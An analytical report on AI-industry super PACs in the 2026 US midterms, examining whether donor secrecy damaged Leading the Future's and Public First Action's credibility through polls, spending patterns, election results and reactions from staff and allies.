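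Unpopularity can't fully explain why the advertisements left AI out, because Public First's position is popular and its advertisements didn't mention AI either. A simpler explanation is that few people choose candidates based on AI. Rogelberg reports that when the research firm Blue Rose asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. A super PAC that wants to help a candidate will usually talk about whatever wins votes in that district. According to Obsolete, the crypto industry's super PAC likewise never mentioned cryptocurrency in its 2022 attacks.

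### What polls say about AI money

The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future, commissioned the poll most often cited as evidence of a backlash. Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed that candidate. A quarter said they would switch parties to vote for someone who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres, according to *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026). Charles Blaettler, the Guardrails Alliance's political director, said AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby.

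These answers probably overstate what voters would do. Respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster they disapprove of special-interest money, and the question drew their attention to money they might never have noticed. It is also unclear which groups they had in mind. The Guardrails Alliance is itself a super PAC concerned with AI, and much of its early money came from OpenAI employees.

Other surveys support the broader finding that people are wary of the industry. Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report in *Poll* that a Politico poll found widespread scepticism about both AI and crypto, and they warn of a possible conflict for candidates who benefit from the two industries' money. In a March NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

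None of these polls compared anonymous donors with named ones. The Guardrails question concerned support that the voter *knows* about. If the answers are even roughly right, a candidate is better off when voters don't find out, and a bland committee name that nobody looks up helps the donor. The polls therefore give both networks a motive for secrecy. They can't show what happens to a group when voters discover that it hid its donors, although some of the experiments with invented candidates suggest that voters mind.

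### The retreat from the general election

After New York, the networks spent much less. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, mostly into competitive races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and Public First had spent $1.1 million, all in the previous few days. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which would be about $3 million.

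Leading the Future's only real contest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs eventually spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That was about 7% or 8% of the two networks' candidate spending in the cycle. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

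Sledge's sources thought the networks had realised how unpopular they were. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, the campaign-finance watchdog, said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If he is right, the retreat is evidence that the networks had lost a lot of credibility with voters, or at least feared losing it.

However, neither network has said that this was why it pulled back, and more ordinary explanations exist. Most congressional seats are safe for one party, so the primary decides who holds them. Both networks also support Democrats and Republicans, so they have less reason than a party committee to spend heavily on which party controls Congress. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge himself suggested that the aim might be "to buy themselves a few friends" who could block a bill,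 which members in safe seats could do just as well.

Public First's behaviour is particularly hard to attribute to embarrassment, because the group favours the more popular side of the argument yet held back even more than its rival. It may instead have been short of election money, since its super PACs had only $1.8 million at the end of June and could not use Anthropic's gifts.

We can't learn much about donor secrecy from the retreat either. Public First's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said in October that "Leading the Future is going dark", but he seems to have meant that it had stopped advertising, because he added that its biggest backers were walking away. But in September, Leading the Future's nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors, announced a large campaign for data centres. A move from spending on candidates to issue advertising would make the money harder to trace,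 whatever the reason for the move.

### What wins and losses cannot show

Super PACs often quote the share of their candidates who won. This figure is a poor measure of their influence, because they can choose to support likely winners. Fairshake, the crypto network, boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

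The AI networks' record follows the same pattern. In April, Shaw (2026) reported in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* that the industry groups had won nearly all their races. White found that by November, AI and crypto super PACs were still unbeaten in safe races, but most of their money in competitive races had gone to losing candidates. Leading the Future's large donors had been on the public record since the end of January, so voters discovering who they were can't explain the change.

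The losses are as hard to interpret as the wins. Stan reports that most of the Republicans that either AI network backed in the closest races lost. A poor election for Republicans overall would produce that result even if no voter had heard of either network. In New York, the defeated candidate had more AI money behind him than against him, but Lasher had Bloomberg's money and Nadler's endorsement. Nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the AI funding, so researchers cannot measure its effect.

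Win rates are an even worse guide to credibility. Kovacevich's account of signalling implies that a group can lose an election and still frighten legislators, and a group that wins may have convinced voters that it is trying to buy Congress.

### How politicians and the press saw Public First

Secrecy appears to have helped Public First Action's credibility most among political professionals. From February to April, the press assumed that Anthropic's $20 million would reach the network's super PACs. Transformer argued that the mistake "likely helped Public First" by making it look like a match for Leading the Future. Observers could expect a company growing as fast as Anthropic to give many millions more. Politicians might then support stricter rules with less fear of losing their seats, and the network would gain a reputation for electoral strength without spending the money.

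This is a plausible argument about how politicians think, but Transformer named no legislator or office that acted on the mistaken belief. Donors' behaviour is only slightly more informative. The nonprofit says it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, well after the correction, so its totals show no sign that the correction damaged its standing with donors.

The correction hurt the network's standing with journalists by leading Transformer to ask who was paying for the super PACs, which the network still has not said. It also came too late to change many people's descriptions of the network. In June, a Fortune headline called the New York race a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the article said "Public First Action backed by Anthropic" had helped pay for the pro-Bores campaign.

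That description strengthened the accusation that the network serves a single company. The accusation would have existed anyway, because Anthropic is the nonprofit's largest known donor and several of its employees gave to the super PACs. But the nonprofit could have weakened it by showing that the election money came from a broad group of other people. Because it kept those donors private, Anthropic was the only large name anyone could attach to the spending. Anthropic got both credit and blame for a campaign it says it did not fund.

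Leading the Future also appeared to have more money than its filings showed, though for a different reason. When Transformer wrote about Anthropic's restriction in April, Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million but had disclosed $50 million. In June, Axios was still reporting "over $100 million", but the network's main super PAC had reported receipts of only $75.8 million by the end of that month, according to Fearn. The larger figures may include promised money, or gifts to Build American AI, which does not report its donors. Either way, the network's opponents and allies had to rely partly on its own claims to judge its strength.

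### Congressional offices and OpenAI's attempts at distance

OpenAI had difficulty in Washington because people there knew who had given the money. Dave Kasten's account that congressional offices attributed Leading the Future's wishes to OpenAI is anecdotal, but some OpenAI staff evidently recognised the problem. In June, OpenAI published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher there, welcomed the post because employees "can now show congressional staff this blogpost", Transformer reported.

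The confusion could mislead legislators about policy as well as money. An OpenAI employee using the pseudonym Roon wrote that Leading the Future and the company's global affairs team had "entirely opposite views on certain issues", according to Obsolete. A legislator's office that assumed the two groups agreed might think OpenAI opposed a state law that the company had endorsed.

OpenAI's June post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), also said that advocacy groups should avoid astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement. Days later, Transformer reports, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor working for it had run several of the anonymous X accounts that Johnston and Lorenz had exposed. The admission is much stronger evidence than the pattern of who shared the accounts' posts, because it establishes that someone working for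 the nonprofit was responsible. It does not show that the nonprofit ordered the posts or knew about them.

The timing was awkward for OpenAI, which had just asked people to judge it by its own conduct. Chris Lehane had also tried to distance the company from Leading the Future, telling one interviewer that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". Obsolete, which is very critical of the company, wrote that hardly anyone outside OpenAI believed the denials. No survey of congressional staff has tested this claim.

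### Allied groups

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition offers the best evidence that secrecy itself did harm, because at least two groups withdrew after learning that OpenAI was behind it. Josh Golin, who runs the advocacy group FairPlay for Kids, found out before joining and declined, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*.

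Golin objected to the sponsor, telling the San Francisco Standard that the company should not set the rules for its own dealings with children. He might well have refused an email that named OpenAI in its first line. Disclosure would have prevented the complaint from the nonprofit leader who called the coalition's emails misleading, but the coalition would probably also have had fewer early members. Secrecy may have gained OpenAI a few endorsements for a few weeks, but it also led to withdrawals and a story in the national press.

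No AI safety group is known to have broken with Public First Action over its anonymous donors. Groups that share the network's aims have little reason to attack it in an election year, so their silence doesn't prove they approve.

### Employees

OpenAI's staff were perhaps the audience that mattered most to the company. Experienced AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other work, so they can object more freely than most employees. In May, some employees confronted Lehane about Leading the Future at a meeting that one of them described to Transformer as tense. The June post reassured at least a few. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that he was happy with it and that he disliked "a lot of things" he had heard about the super PAC.

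Fearn reports that Wolfe was also among seven OpenAI employees who together gave more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance. One of them, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, and the same amount to Dream NYC, another super PAC supporting Bores. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave a total of $86,000 directly to Bores's campaign, according to Mission Local. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told the paper that these employees "are not blindly following what their employers are doing".

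Brockman told staff in June that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI led him to decide against giving more, according to Stan. The group had an interest in taking credit, but Brockman's message supports its claim of internal pressure. Bruce Freed, whose Center for Political Accountability presses companies to disclose political spending, told Fearn that executives' personal contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company". A hidden donation would have spared OpenAI this dispute while it stayed hidden. If it had then leaked, staff could also have objected to the concealment.

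Anthropic has had no comparable public revolt. Its chief executive and many of its staff gave to the same side, and 45 employees gave Bores a total of $254,000. Because they agreed with the network's aims, their donations are weak evidence of what they think of its anonymous donors.

### Was secrecy the cause?

Each network's troubles have several possible causes, and most of the evidence fits more than one. The table shows whether anyone's identity was hidden in each case.

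| What happened | Kind of evidence | Was a funder hidden? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups left OpenAI's child-safety coalition | Withdrawals | Yes, the coalition's emails left OpenAI out | Distrust of OpenAI |
| Voters said AI super PAC support would put them off | Poll | No, the question assumed they knew | Dislike of AI companies; the wording |
| Bores lost in New York | Vote | Yes, most of Public First's money came from unnamed donors | Lasher's backers; the amount spent |
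| Graham lost in South Carolina | Vote | Partly, because one super PAC had no listed donors | Anger about data centres; a bad night for Republicans |
| OpenAI staff criticised Leading the Future | Statements and donations | No | The group's tactics and policies |
| Congressional offices took Leading the Future for OpenAI | Anecdote | No | Brockman's gift; Lehane's role |

Public dislike of the industry explains much of its trouble at the polls, even without secrecy. Stan reports that on the night Graham lost, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. A ballot measure has no candidate for a super PAC to embarrass, so those results are hard to blame on hidden donors.

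The size of the spending is a weaker explanation, at least by itself. The winner in New York had $10 million in support from a super PAC backed by a famous billionaire. Voters may object less to the amount of money than to its coming from an industry they distrust or people they associate with Trump.

Deceptive tactics are harder to separate from secrecy because several of them consisted of hiding a sponsor. Johnston and Lorenz would have had no story about the paired X accounts if those had named Build American AI. But full donor disclosure would not have prevented the deception. Leading the Future's super PAC reported its large donors on time, and a vendor working for its sister nonprofit still ran fake accounts.

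Named people gave nearly all the money in Leading the Future's super PACs, while unnamed donors gave most of the money in Public First's. Leading the Future still came off worse, losing a promised $25 million, drawing protests from OpenAI employees and becoming a target in campaign advertisements. Because it also had less popular policies and worse tactics, this rough comparison shows only that other things mattered more than anonymity in 2026, and anonymity may still have done some harm.

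Public First's secrecy also hasn't been tested as OpenAI's was, because nobody has yet found out who its donors are. If they turn out to be thousands of worried citizens, the network will have hidden a fact that would have helped its credibility, but if a large share of the money came from people with a financial stake in Anthropic, the accusation that it serves one company will be much harder to answer than it was in April.
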